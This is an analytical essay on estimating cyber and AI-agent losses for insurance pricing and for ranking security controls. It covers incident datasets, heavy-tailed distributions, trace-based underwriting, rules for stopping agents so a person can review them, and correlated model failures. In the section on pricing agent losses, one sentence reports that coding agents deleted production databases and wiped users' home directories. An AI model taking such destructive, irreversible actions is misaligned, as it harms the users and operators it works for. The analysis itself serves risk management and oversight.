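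Collecting enough claims to rank controls would take a long time. Suppose that 1% of companies without a filter claim for an AI-related loss each year, and that a filter halves the rate. Even if companies adopted filters at random, a one-year study would need about 4,700 companies with a filter and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Ranking two filters, one that cuts claims by 50% and another that cuts them by 40%, would require about 86,000 companies using each. If insurers asked only whether a company had a filter, they would also group together products that range from useless to nearly perfect in laboratory tests.

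A company that runs an AI agent thousands of times a day could compare two filters sooner by copying the phishing trials. It could assign each low-risk session at random to one of the filters, keep the agent's other restrictions in place, and count the injections that get through. Random assignment would spread careful and careless users evenly between the filters, and successful injections should be far more common than insurance claims. The company would still have to estimate what each successful injection costs, and the filter that blocks more injections this year could block fewer than the other next year, when the attackers may be different.

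## What incident and loss records can calibrate

A trial on live sessions can show which filter blocks more injections, but not how often a company suffers a serious loss or how much that loss costs. Analysts usually estimate those inputs from records of past incidents. Such records describe a typical loss fairly well, but they give a much less reliable estimate of the average loss, which an expected-loss model needs, because a few enormous losses make up most of that average. Records of AI incidents are even sparser and mostly omit financial losses.

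### How often companies have incidents

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 security incidents, which the data company Zywave compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. About 3,000 incidents a quarter entered the public record in 2024, up from about 450 in 2008. The study estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% to 9.3% over that period.

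That rate depends on which organisations the analyst counts. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so the Cyentia Institute divides by the number in the database, all of which have had at least one incident. The resulting 9.3% is too high for a company picked at random, and the institute calls it an upper bound. It prefers this more cautious figure because it reasons that organisations prone to incidents have probably had one already.

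Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate claim rates. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that US regulators counted 56,323 claims and 5.84 million policies for 2025, or one claim per 104 policies. Claims rose by 20% in a year, but policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. Some of that fall may come from new policies that ran for only part of the year. In May, Insurance Journal (2026) reported much higher rates for the insurer Chubb, with roughly ten claims per 100 policies for large customers and just over five for midsize ones.

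An analyst could therefore defend any annual frequency from 1% to 10%, and that choice can easily determine whether a control is worth buying.

The records don't show a clear trend either. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites two counts that point in opposite directions. By the end of September, the US cybersecurity agency had added 246 flaws to its list of those that attackers exploit, one more than in all of 2025. But a privacy group counted 1,969 data breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. Recent figures also tend to be too low because incidents take time to become public. The Zywave data showed a sharp drop at the end of 2024, which disappeared when the Cyentia Institute substituted more than 3,500 incidents that the monitoring service Feedly had found in news coverage.

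### What an incident costs

Most incidents in the Zywave data have no loss figure, and the Cyentia Institute doesn't give the exact share. Insurance claims offer a second view. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US claims, of which 38,181 had a recorded loss. The two sources, and the events that Feedly found, give very different pictures:

| Records | Median loss | High percentile | Average |
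|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public incidents with a known loss, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | 95th: $32 million | $14 million |
| Incidents in news coverage, 2024 | $28.5 million | 95th: $787 million | not published |
| US insurance claims with a loss, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | 97.5th: $5 million | over $1 million |

The medians differ by a factor of more than 300, mainly because journalists write about disasters, while insurers also record small claims. Verizon withholds its average, saying only that it has seven figures, so that nobody quotes it in place of the full distribution. It also treats its loss figures as minimums, because claims leave out uninsured costs and losses above the policy limit.

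The first row is enough to fit a lognormal distribution, which the chatbot calculation used for an expert's range:

1. The 95th percentile is 53 times the median, and the natural logarithm of 53 is 3.97.
2. On a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation σ is 3.97 / 1.645, or 2.41.
3. The mean of a lognormal is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here that factor is about 18, which gives a mean of $11.1 million.

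About 89% of losses are smaller than the fitted mean. The largest 5% of losses account for 78% of the total, and the largest 1% for 54%. The fit is quite good, but the observed average is even higher than the fitted mean, at $14 million, or 23 times the median. The fitted mean is also very sensitive to the 95th percentile. It would triple if that percentile were $64 million instead of $32 million and the median stayed the same.

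Company size explains some of this spread. The first two columns of figures come from the Cyentia Institute, and the means are lognormal fits to them:

| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | Fitted mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | $3.4 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | $18 million |
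| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266 million | $154 million |

A small company that used the overall average of $14 million would overstate its severity more than fivefold, but equally for all its controls.

The type of incident matters more for a ranking, because different controls prevent different types. Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss from accidental disclosure and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 to $6,900, while the median loss from ransomware rose from about $155,000 to $3.2 million. An analyst who used the same loss figure for both categories would greatly overvalue a control against accidental disclosure relative to one against ransomware.

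### Matching the frequency to the severity

Multiplying the 9.3% chance of an incident by the $14 million average loss gives an expected loss of about $1.3 million a year. That is almost certainly too high for a typical company, because the 9.3% covers all incidents, while the $14 million average covers only those with a known loss. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its loss records are more complete for major incidents than for minor ones.

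Very large losses provide a rough check. Under the lognormal fit, about one loss in 930 exceeds $1 billion. Even at the 2008 rate of 450 incidents a quarter, the fit would predict about ten such losses in five years. The extreme-loss edition of the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) found only five between 2015 and 2019, when incidents were more frequent, so the incidents without a loss figure must mostly have been cheaper.

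The error depends on how many losses are missing. If a fifth of incidents have recorded losses averaging $14 million and the rest cost $100,000 on average, the true average is $2.9 million, about a fifth of the recorded average.

Insurance data can lead to the same error. Only 55% of Verizon's claims had a recorded loss, so multiplying the frequency of all claims by the average recorded loss would overstate the insurers' expected cost by a factor of 1.8. Chubb's figures are safer because its frequency and severity presumably describe the same claims. Its midsize customers made just over five claims per 100 policies, averaging about $759,000 each, or roughly $38,000 per policy per year. That excludes whatever the customers paid themselves.

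### When the average has no limit

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean. A Pareto distribution may not. For losses above some threshold *m*, it sets

chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*m* / *x*)^α

where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The following table takes losses that all exceed $1 million and shows how much each range of losses adds to the average:

| Size of loss | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
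|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 million to $10 million | $2.05 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $0.65 million | $2.3 million | $3.7 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.21 million | $2.3 million | $5.9 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $0.06 million | $2.3 million | $9.3 million |
| **Average over all sizes** | **$3 million** | **no limit** | **no limit** |

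At a tail index of 1.5, larger losses are so much rarer that they add less and less to the expected loss. At an index of 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold increase in loss size adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 1, the rarest losses contribute the most.

Real losses may well have an index below 1 over much of their range. In Verizon's data, 10% of losses exceed $920,000 and 2.5% exceed $5 million. The share falls fourfold as the loss grows 5.4-fold, which gives an index of 0.82. The Cyentia Institute studied 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019. Just over a quarter exceeded $100 million and five reached $1 billion, which gives an index of about 0.73. With only five events at the top, however, the true value could be above 1.

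A company can't lose more than it has, so an infinite average loss doesn't mean it should spend without limit on security. But its expected loss then depends largely on the most it can lose. With an index of 0.8 in the example above, a company that can lose at most $100 million has an average loss of $8.6 million, and one that can lose up to $10 billion has an average loss of $27.5 million, even though both have the same chance of losing more than $10 million.

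If the index is between 1 and 2, the true average is finite, but the sample average approaches it very slowly. Halving the typical error of a sample average takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as many losses, where α is the index. That is eight times as many at an index of 1.5, the figure Kuypers and Maillart found for staff hours, 64 times at 1.2, and about 2,000 times at 1.1. The sample average will usually be too low until a very large loss occurs and abruptly raises it.

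More than one record depends on single events in this way. NotPetya, a wave of destructive malware in 2017, accounts for $3.5 billion of the $18 billion lost in the 103 extreme events. According to the Cyentia Institute, a more recent edition examines the costliest 5% of incidents from the past five years. Under the lognormal fit, those incidents would account for more than three quarters of all losses.

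Counting exposed records instead of dollars doesn't avoid the problem. Stevenson reports that one breach of the education platform Canvas accounts for nearly 80% of the 343 million exposures the privacy group counted in the first half of 2026. The 275 million figure for Canvas comes from the attackers, and nobody has verified it. Public filings confirm about 18,400 people.

### The Binance theft

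In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance within minutes. Scripps News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026) calls it the biggest crypto heist in history. The sum is more than a third of the total for all 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019.

The loss raises the average more in a smaller dataset. Adding it to 10,000 losses that average $14 million would raise the average to $14.6 million. With 1,000 such losses, the average would rise to $20.3 million, and with 100, it would rise to almost $77 million. The median would hardly change in any of these cases.

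The theft also shows how hard it is to assign a loss to a single cause. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that these steps helped them reach the devices of Binance's wallet engineers. An analyst could classify the theft as deception of staff, tampered software or misuse of AI, and each label would favour a different control.

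Suppose that a group of exchanges has pooled its earlier records. Fake recruiters have cost them $800 million in total, and hijacked AI tools $200 million. Training staff to recognise fake recruiters would halve the first kind of loss, and limits on what the AI tools can do would halve the second. The two controls cost the same. The analyst then has to decide where to put the $6.34 billion:

| Where the theft is counted | Training removes | Limits on AI tools remove |
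|---|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | $400 million | $100 million |
| Under fake recruiters | $3,570 million | $100 million |
| Under hijacked AI tools | $400 million | $3,270 million |
| Under both | $3,570 million | $3,270 million |

Changing how the theft is labeled reverses the ranking. If the attackers needed both steps, the most defensible choice is to count the theft under both, because blocking either step would have stopped them. The two savings can't be added, since the company can prevent the same theft only once. But if the attackers could have succeeded without the AI tool, limits on it deserve much less credit. A list of the steps they took doesn't show whether they needed the tool.

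Existing databases would probably not file the theft under AI. The Cyentia Institute assigns each incident to exactly one of nine patterns, such as ransomware or system intrusion, according to its primary nature, and none of the nine is about AI. Insurers' claims data may also miss AI's role. In June, Insurance Journal (2026) reported a claims study in which AI did not yet appear as a stand-alone cause of claims but made existing threats worse. A hijacked AI tool that leads to a theft could therefore add to the losses without being recorded as a cause.

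Labels also vary between sources. Software supply chain compromise, which might include a tampered developer tool, ranked last of nine ways into a network in the Cyentia Institute's own data for 2024, but third in Feedly's. The study suggests that journalists are keener than companies to dig for such details. A company could set different priorities for its controls depending on which list it used.

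### What the 92% in IBM's survey leaves out

Surveys that ask directly about AI avoid some of these labelling problems. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the organisations came from 16 countries and the breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026.

IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Attacks in which the attackers used AI cost about $1 million more, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of attacks on a company's own AI systems. For those, IBM reports averages of $6.07 million for model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. Only about 120 of the 602 organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, so each average is based on some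 part of that group. If losses vary as much as they do in the lognormal fit, even an average over all 120 would have a standard error larger than the average itself. IBM's averages are probably more precise than that, because its 2024 sample left out the largest breaches, but the 3% difference between the two is still far too small to rank them.

The survey's most striking figure is that 92% of the organisations with an attack on their AI lacked proper access controls for it. It is tempting to conclude that such controls would have prevented most of the attacks. That doesn't follow, because the controls might be just as rare among organisations that had no such attack. If *q* is the share of all comparable organisations that lack the controls, then

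attack rate without controls / attack rate with controls = (0.92 / 0.08) / (*q* / (1 − *q*))

The same 92% is compatible with very different effects:

| Share of all organisations without the controls | Ratio of attack rates | Apparent effect of the controls |
|---:|---:|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 87% fewer attacks |
| 80% | 2.9 | 65% fewer attacks |
| 92% | 1.0 | none |
| 95% | 0.6 | 65% more attacks |

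Another of IBM's figures comes closest to the missing share. Only 40% of the organisations said they used access controls on AI models and data, which would put *q* at 60%. About 31% of those without controls then had an attack on their AI, compared with 4% of those with them. If access controls produced this 87% reduction, they would be an excellent purchase.

I would not put that number into a model. The two figures may not describe the same thing, because one covers using access controls and the other covers lacking *proper* ones. A company whose controls have just failed might well say they weren't proper. If 40 of the roughly 111 organisations in the 92% had some controls, the attack rates would be 20% without controls and 21% with them, and the effect would disappear.

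Every organisation in the survey had also suffered a breach, so the sample leaves out companies whose controls prevented one. This would make the controls look less useful than they are. Companies that barely use AI bias the comparison in the same direction, because they have little reason to control access to it and few AI systems to attack. A usable estimate would need a sample of companies that run similar AI systems, chosen regardless of whether they had been breached, with a record of each company's controls from before the year being studied.

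### Public databases of AI incidents

Public databases of AI incidents also lack this comparison group. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines the 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository in which generative AI was at fault. It classifies each incident by what the system produced (text, images, audio or video), who was harmed, and which of 41 kinds of harm and 14 kinds of failure occurred.

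None of these fields records how much money anyone lost or how many people were using the system when it failed. Without the number of users, a count of incidents can't be converted into a frequency. Suppose a database holds 200 chatbot incidents and 20 agent incidents. If people use chatbots 100 times as often as agents, each use of an agent is ten times as likely to cause an incident as each use of a chatbot.

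The severity of the harm is also uncertain. When a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This is a sensible way to map what could go wrong, but it would inflate any loss estimate based on the codes. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly.

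In most of the 499 incidents, the people harmed were not the ones using the system. An earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, which Li and colleagues cite, found the reverse. Harm to outsiders adds to a company's own expected loss only if it leads to claims, fines or lost customers. A database could therefore contain many serious incidents that cost the companies responsible almost nothing.

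Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't represent the true scope or frequency of harm, yet they use the counts to argue for prioritizing non-technical measures such as public education. The counts are better suited to checking a model's list of scenarios for gaps. If the reports repeatedly describe misuse by outsiders and a company's model has no row for it, the model is incomplete, however often such misuse actually occurs.

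### Nearly a million machine records

Calibration works much better when there are many outcomes. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) presents the Loss Event Frequency Security Analyser (LEFSA), which estimates the chance that a given computer will be part of a security incident in the following week. Peters and Eian work for Mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that monitors its customers' machines.

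Peters and Eian used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines in 23 organisations. This gave 952,770 records, each covering one machine in one week, and 0.134% of them, or about 1,280, involved an incident. The model's inputs were each machine's exposure, software flaws, security controls and recent threats, and whether it had an incident the week before. The researchers trained the model on all weeks up to a given point, tested it on the next week, then moved forward a week and repeated this.

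Some of the results are less impressive than they look. The forecasts were 99.87% accurate, but predicting no incidents on any machine would have been about as accurate. The average gap between forecast and observed frequencies was 0.094 percentage points, which is 70% of the average risk. A forecast of zero for every machine would have had a gap of about 0.134 points.

The model's ranking of the machines is the stronger result. When one machine later had an incident and another did not, the model gave the first a higher risk 90% of the time. The best predictor was an incident in the previous week, so part of this success may come from incidents that lasted more than a week. Even so, the ranking is good evidence for deciding which machines to check first.

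Data on this scale could also rank controls that protect single machines. A company would need about 35,000 weekly records in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a control that halves the incident rate, assuming it assigned the control to machines at random and incidents were independent. The 23 organisations together produce more than that in one week. The insurance comparison for AI filters would have needed a year of data from 9,400 companies.

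The data provide much less evidence about company-wide losses, because 23 organisations observed for 12 weeks add up to only 5.3 company-years. If a company has a 9.3% chance of a serious incident each year, the expected number of incidents in that period is about 0.5, and the most likely number is zero. Observing 100 such incidents would take the same 23 organisations about 47 years.

Adding up the forecasts for individual machines doesn't get around this, because incidents on different machines tend to happen together. Peters and Eian found that the variance of total incident counts was 37 times what it would be if machines were independent. If the same factor applied to a company with 10,000 machines, which should expect about 13 incidents a week, the standard deviation would be about 22 instead of 3.7. A week in which ransomware hits hundreds of machines can cause a company-wide loss,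 but it is practically impossible under independence. Peters and Eian leave modelling these links to future work, and their data contain no loss amounts.

A ranking based on machine incidents can therefore favour the wrong control. Suppose a company has 500 small incidents a year at $2,000 each, and an email filter would prevent half of them, saving $500,000 a year. Barriers between parts of the network would prevent none of these incidents, but they would cut the yearly chance of a $20 million company-wide loss from 5% to 2%, saving an expected $600,000 a year. A trial on single machines would show a benefit from the filter and none from the barriers. The barriers are worth more if those rates are right, but five years of company records are too few to distinguish a 5% rate from a 2% rate.

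## Pricing the losses of AI agents without a claims history

Insurers that want to cover AI agents cannot wait decades for company records to accumulate. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted production databases and wiped users' home directories with single commands, but too few claims have closed to show how often this happens or what it costs on average. Modellers therefore have to get frequencies and severities from other sources.

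### From a log of actions to a price

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, start from the trace, the log of everything an agent did during a task. They call their method trace-economic underwriting. It prices each task separately, because a model that only reads documents for one customer may move money for another. The calculation has five steps:

1. Software sorts each logged action into a class, such as read, write, delete or financial transaction.
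2. Fixed rules score the action on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. A weighted sum of these scores is multiplied by the action's irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion.
3. The trace score *R* is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average over the riskiest fifth of actions.
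4. The chance of a loss is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).
5. Multiplying that chance by the size of the loss gives the expected loss. For an insurance claim, the method also subtracts the deductible, applies the policy limit, and discounts losses that would be hard to attribute.

In one example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files, and the migration accounts for most of the risk. The formula gives a 22.1% chance of losing $29,200, or an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which matches the expected loss plus a 5% margin, $50 for administration, and 30% of $18,327, the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The last component makes up 45% of the premium.

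The formula's default settings look wrong for harmless tasks. An agent that only read files would have a trace score of zero, but the formula would still give it a 4.7% chance of a loss, or an expected loss of about $1,385 at the same stakes. Xu and colleagues expect insurers to refit the formula's two numbers for each kind of work.

The decision to have an engineer check the migration first is much less sensitive to such errors. Xu and colleagues put the cost of a coding review at $80, so a review pays for itself if it removes more than about 1.2% of the expected loss. Even if the true expected loss were a tenth of the estimate, the review would need to remove only about 12% of it to break even.

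### Outside losses as a guide to scale

The probabilities and severities in the simulated portfolio come from scenarios:

| Kind of work | Assumed chance of a loss per task | Assumed average loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 |

Xu and colleagues checked these scenarios against two sets of outside records. The first was a public database of 10,037 cyber incidents, which they used to test whether their loss categories covered real incidents. All but one incident fitted at least one category. This is weak support, because the categories are so broad that 93% of incidents fitted "privacy or secret exposure" alone.

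The second was a list of 31 events with known costs. The costs range from $812 for wrong advice by an Air Canada chatbot to $2.3 billion for the cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. The list shows that losses of these sizes can occur, but not how often, because the events were chosen for being notable.

Borrowing severity from outside records makes more sense than borrowing frequency. Restoring a deleted database costs roughly the same whether an employee or an agent deleted it, but an agent may delete databases far more or less often than an employee. Severity estimates based on these records are still very uncertain, however. Only two of the 31 events are financial, and one is Knight Capital's $460 million loss from faulty automated trading.

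The financial scenario is a lognormal distribution with a median of about $163,000 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. The fit to the Cyentia Institute's public incidents had a standard deviation of 2.41. With that spread and the same median, the average financial loss would be about $3 million, six times the scenario's average. The Cyentia data mix companies of all sizes, so 2.41 is probably too wide for one kind of task, but 31 selected events aren't enough to establish that.

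### Which conclusions change

Xu and colleagues first compared trace-based prices with a single flat price for each AI product, using 25,000 simulated tasks. The average pricing error was $17,700 with flat prices and $569 with trace-based prices. Much of that difference is due to the simulation, which draws a true failure probability for each task and then generates the action scores from it with a little noise. On 5,000 real coding traces, the trace score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

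They then compared rules for stopping an agent so that someone can review its next action. These tests used 1,000 real coding traces, but the dollar losses still came from scenarios:

| When to stop the agent | Tasks stopped | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Before any delete, database or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When the estimated saving exceeds the cost of stopping | 18.8% | $3,069 |
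| When a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |

The third rule does best and has the fewest interruptions. It has an advantage because it chooses tasks using the same loss estimates that determine its score.

To test the ranking, Xu and colleagues varied the inputs in 500 random draws, and the main order of the policies stayed the same. They changed the severities for each kind of task and customer, the loss for each individual task, how verifiable claims were, the cost of intervening, and which tools counted as dangerous. They did not vary the model's assumption about the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches. If reviewers catch fewer harmful actions than assumed, all the stopping rules lose value together, so their order might well stay the same. But a control that doesn't depend on reviewers, such as denying the agent permission to delete anything, could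 then rank above all of them.

Another conclusion did change. Xu and colleagues call a deployment viable if its value to the customer covers the expected claim, the cost of any control, administration, and a charge for tail risk. That charge is a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the simulated portfolio, the share of viable deployments was:

| Multiple charged for tail risk | Without control | With control |
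|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 91.6% |
| 0.3 | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 67.5% |

With no charge for tail risk, only expected losses count, and adding the control makes some deployments not worth running. When tail risk is expensive, the control makes many more of them viable. The real coding traces show the same reversal on a smaller scale, from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a rise of 0.3. (The column "with control" can't describe the best choice for each task, although Xu and colleagues label it that way. The best choice could always be to do nothing, so it could never lower the share.)

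The trace score may also mean opposite things in different kinds of work. In coding, a trace with many risky actions tends to indicate failure. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, agents that did very little could be the ones to fail, because company rules blocked them from acting. An insurer that used the coding formula for customer service could charge the safest agents the most.

### Tests in place of claims

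Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a simpler formula for the premium:

premium = severity × probability × usage × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers suffer losses together. The report proposes estimating severity from incident records, the cost of similar human mistakes, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible. It would estimate probability from performance evaluations, which measure how often the agent fails in the conditions it is likely to face. Staff of insurers, brokers and an AI underwriting company helped write the report. They would gain from a larger market, but they are frank about how little data exists.

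Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year and causes a $5,000 loss in one of every 10,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If 1,000 test runs produce no harmful failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would make the expected loss $1.5 million a year. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 test runs with no harmful failure.

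Neither kind of test measures how often real attackers will try, so the insurer still has to get the attempt rate for prompt injection from logs or guess it.

Usage should be easier to measure. Trout and colleagues would base premiums on figures such as the number of model calls, because two companies with the same revenue may use agents to very different extents.

### What would earn a discount

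Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge lower premiums to companies with better safeguards. They cite as precedents premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance. To justify a 25% discount, an insurer would need evidence that the control removes at least a quarter of expected claims.

The number of failures a control prevents can be a poor measure of the loss it prevents. Suppose an agent causes 990 failures a year at $100 each and ten at $50,000 each, for a total of $599,000. A control that halves the number of small failures but has no effect on the large ones prevents almost half of all failures but only 8% of the loss. The test would have to record what each failure would have cost, or at least separate cheap failures from expensive ones.

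A test also needs enough runs. Suppose 1% of runs fail without the control and 0.5% with it, and all failures cost the same. Testers would need about 14,000 independent runs with the control and 14,000 without to have an 80% chance of showing that it cuts expected losses by at least a quarter. Showing only that the control reduces losses at all would take about 4,700 of each. That is the same number as in the earlier comparison of insurance claims, but a company can finish that many test runs in days.

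The test also has to use the customer's own configuration, and if the control is meant to stop attackers, the testers have to adapt their attacks to it. The insurer then needs a way to check that the customer keeps the control switched on, because a discount for a filter that engineers disable a week later would reward the customer for buying it without reducing the loss.

### Borrowed distributions

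Another way to fill the gap is to take the loss distribution of a similar process that doesn't use AI. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution. The example is a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking machines with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with the distribution for the old machines and adds a small probability ε that the AI fails in some extreme way:

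new distribution = (1 − ε) × borrowed distribution + ε × extreme distribution

The averages combine in the same proportions. Suppose the old process loses $10,000 per incident on average. Extreme failures start at $1 million and follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice for heavy tails, with a scale of $2 million. The average extreme loss is then $1 million + $2 million / (1 − ξ), where a larger shape parameter ξ means a heavier tail:

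| Chance that an incident is extreme | Average loss, ξ = 0.5 | Average loss, ξ = 0.8 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $14,990 | $20,990 |
| 1% | $59,900 | $119,900 |
| 2% | $109,800 | $229,800 |

When ξ = 0.5, raising the chance that an incident is an extreme failure from zero to 1% multiplies the average loss per incident by six, even though the other 99% of incidents are unchanged.

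The value of ε can also decide which control ranks first. If one control halves ordinary losses and another of the same price halves extreme ones, the first removes more expected loss when ε is below 0.2%, and the second removes more when ε is above it. Perrier suggests choosing ε by expert judgement, but few experts could say whether one incident in 1,000 or one in 200 will be extreme.

Perrier would refit the distribution as data on the AI system arrive, then test whether its shape still matches the data. Refitting will improve the estimate of ordinary losses fairly quickly, but it takes about 300 incidents without an extreme failure to rule out an ε of 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

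A general test of fit is even less sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those Perrier mentions, measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. Adding a 1% chance of extreme failure changes the cumulative distribution by at most one percentage point. In its standard form, the test needs about 18,500 incidents before a gap that small is statistically significant. An analyst who relied on it could keep using a distribution whose average was one-sixth of the true average.

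### One model, many customers

Insurers normally rely on customers' losses being mostly independent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies a standard insurance result to software subscriptions. If customers' costs are independent, the spread of the total cost relative to its average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of customers, so having four times as many customers halves the relative spread.

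Customers of one AI model are not independent in this way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a faulty update, a security flaw or a regulator's order to withdraw a model would simultaneously affect every company that uses it. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of the market.

Xu and colleagues give a scenario with 100,000 customers in which a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year and costs each customer $50,000. Every customer has an expected loss of $500, and the total is $50 million. Adding the expected losses gives the correct average whether or not the failures are shared, but the outcomes are completely different:

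| | Failures independent | Failure shared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected total | $50 million | $50 million |
| Typical year | $47 million to $53 million | $0 |
| One year in 100 | about $54 million | $5 billion |

An insurer with $60 million set aside would almost never run out of money in the first case. In the second, it would have a 1% chance of ruin each year, and insuring more customers who use the same model wouldn't reduce that chance.

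*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives how bad the tail remains as the number of systems grows. For a shared event with a probability below 5%, the average harm per system in the worst 5% of cases approaches

(shared harm × chance of shared event) / 0.05 + average separate harm

If a shared harm of 1 has a 3% chance of occurring and the separate harm averages 0.15, this gives 0.75, about four times the expected harm of 0.18. A simulation with up to 2,048 systems settled at 0.752.

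Under this formula, an insurer and its customers can rank the same controls differently. Suppose the 100,000 customers also have $50 million a year in independent losses, and control A would cut those by $12 million. Control B, perhaps a backup model from another provider, would cut the cost of a shared failure by 20%, reducing expected loss by $10 million. If the controls cost the same, A ranks first by expected loss. But in the worst 5% of years, A reduces the average total loss by about $12 million and B reduces it by $200 million. An insurer that charges the expected loss plus 30 cents for each dollar of that average would value A at about $16 million and B at $70 million.

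Many insurers avoid the problem by excluding failures of the underlying model and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars, which leaves customers to bear the uncovered losses. A backup model might then earn no discount, even though it removes a real loss, so a company shouldn't treat the insurer's discounts as a ranking of its controls.

Trout and colleagues, however, judge the risk of shared losses to be low or manageable for now. They note that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most developers keep a backup from another provider. They expect the risk to grow quickly as companies depend more on agents.

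### Will claims data arrive in time?

Insurers argue that prices will improve with experience. Trout and colleagues expect claims eventually to provide the missing data on how often losses occur, and they point to earlier technologies that insurers learned to price. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had almost no accident data, yet they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be about the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000.

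The same report also contains the strongest objection to relying on claims. The length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The claims from that policy would then involve agents that many customers no longer use.

More data doesn't necessarily help when the risk is changing. Suppose an insurer with a constant amount of business receives 80, 40, 20 and 10 claims in four successive years, and the number keeps halving. It should expect five next year. Averaging all four years gives 37.5, or 7.5 times the expected number. Using only the latest year gives ten, which is double the expected number and has a typical random error of about three claims. A halving each year is plausible, since Trout and colleagues estimate that public AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between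 2023 and 2025, though they warn that the data are noisy. Severity seems to be rising as agents take on more serious work.

Old claims can also give the wrong ranking of controls, because a new model may change the value of some controls more than others. A model that resists most prompt injections on its own makes an input filter less valuable, while a limit on how much money the agent can transfer still prevents large mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest that insurers should reassess a policy after a major model upgrade, and Trout and colleagues favour repeating the tests as often as every quarter.

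An insurer could still use claims to check whether those tests predict losses. Suppose it has 10,000 similar customers and receives 100 claims in a year, 67 of them from the half with the worse test scores. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 1,000 years, so the insurer could reasonably base its prices on the scores. It still would not know whether improving a customer's score prevents claims, because careful companies may both score better and claim less.
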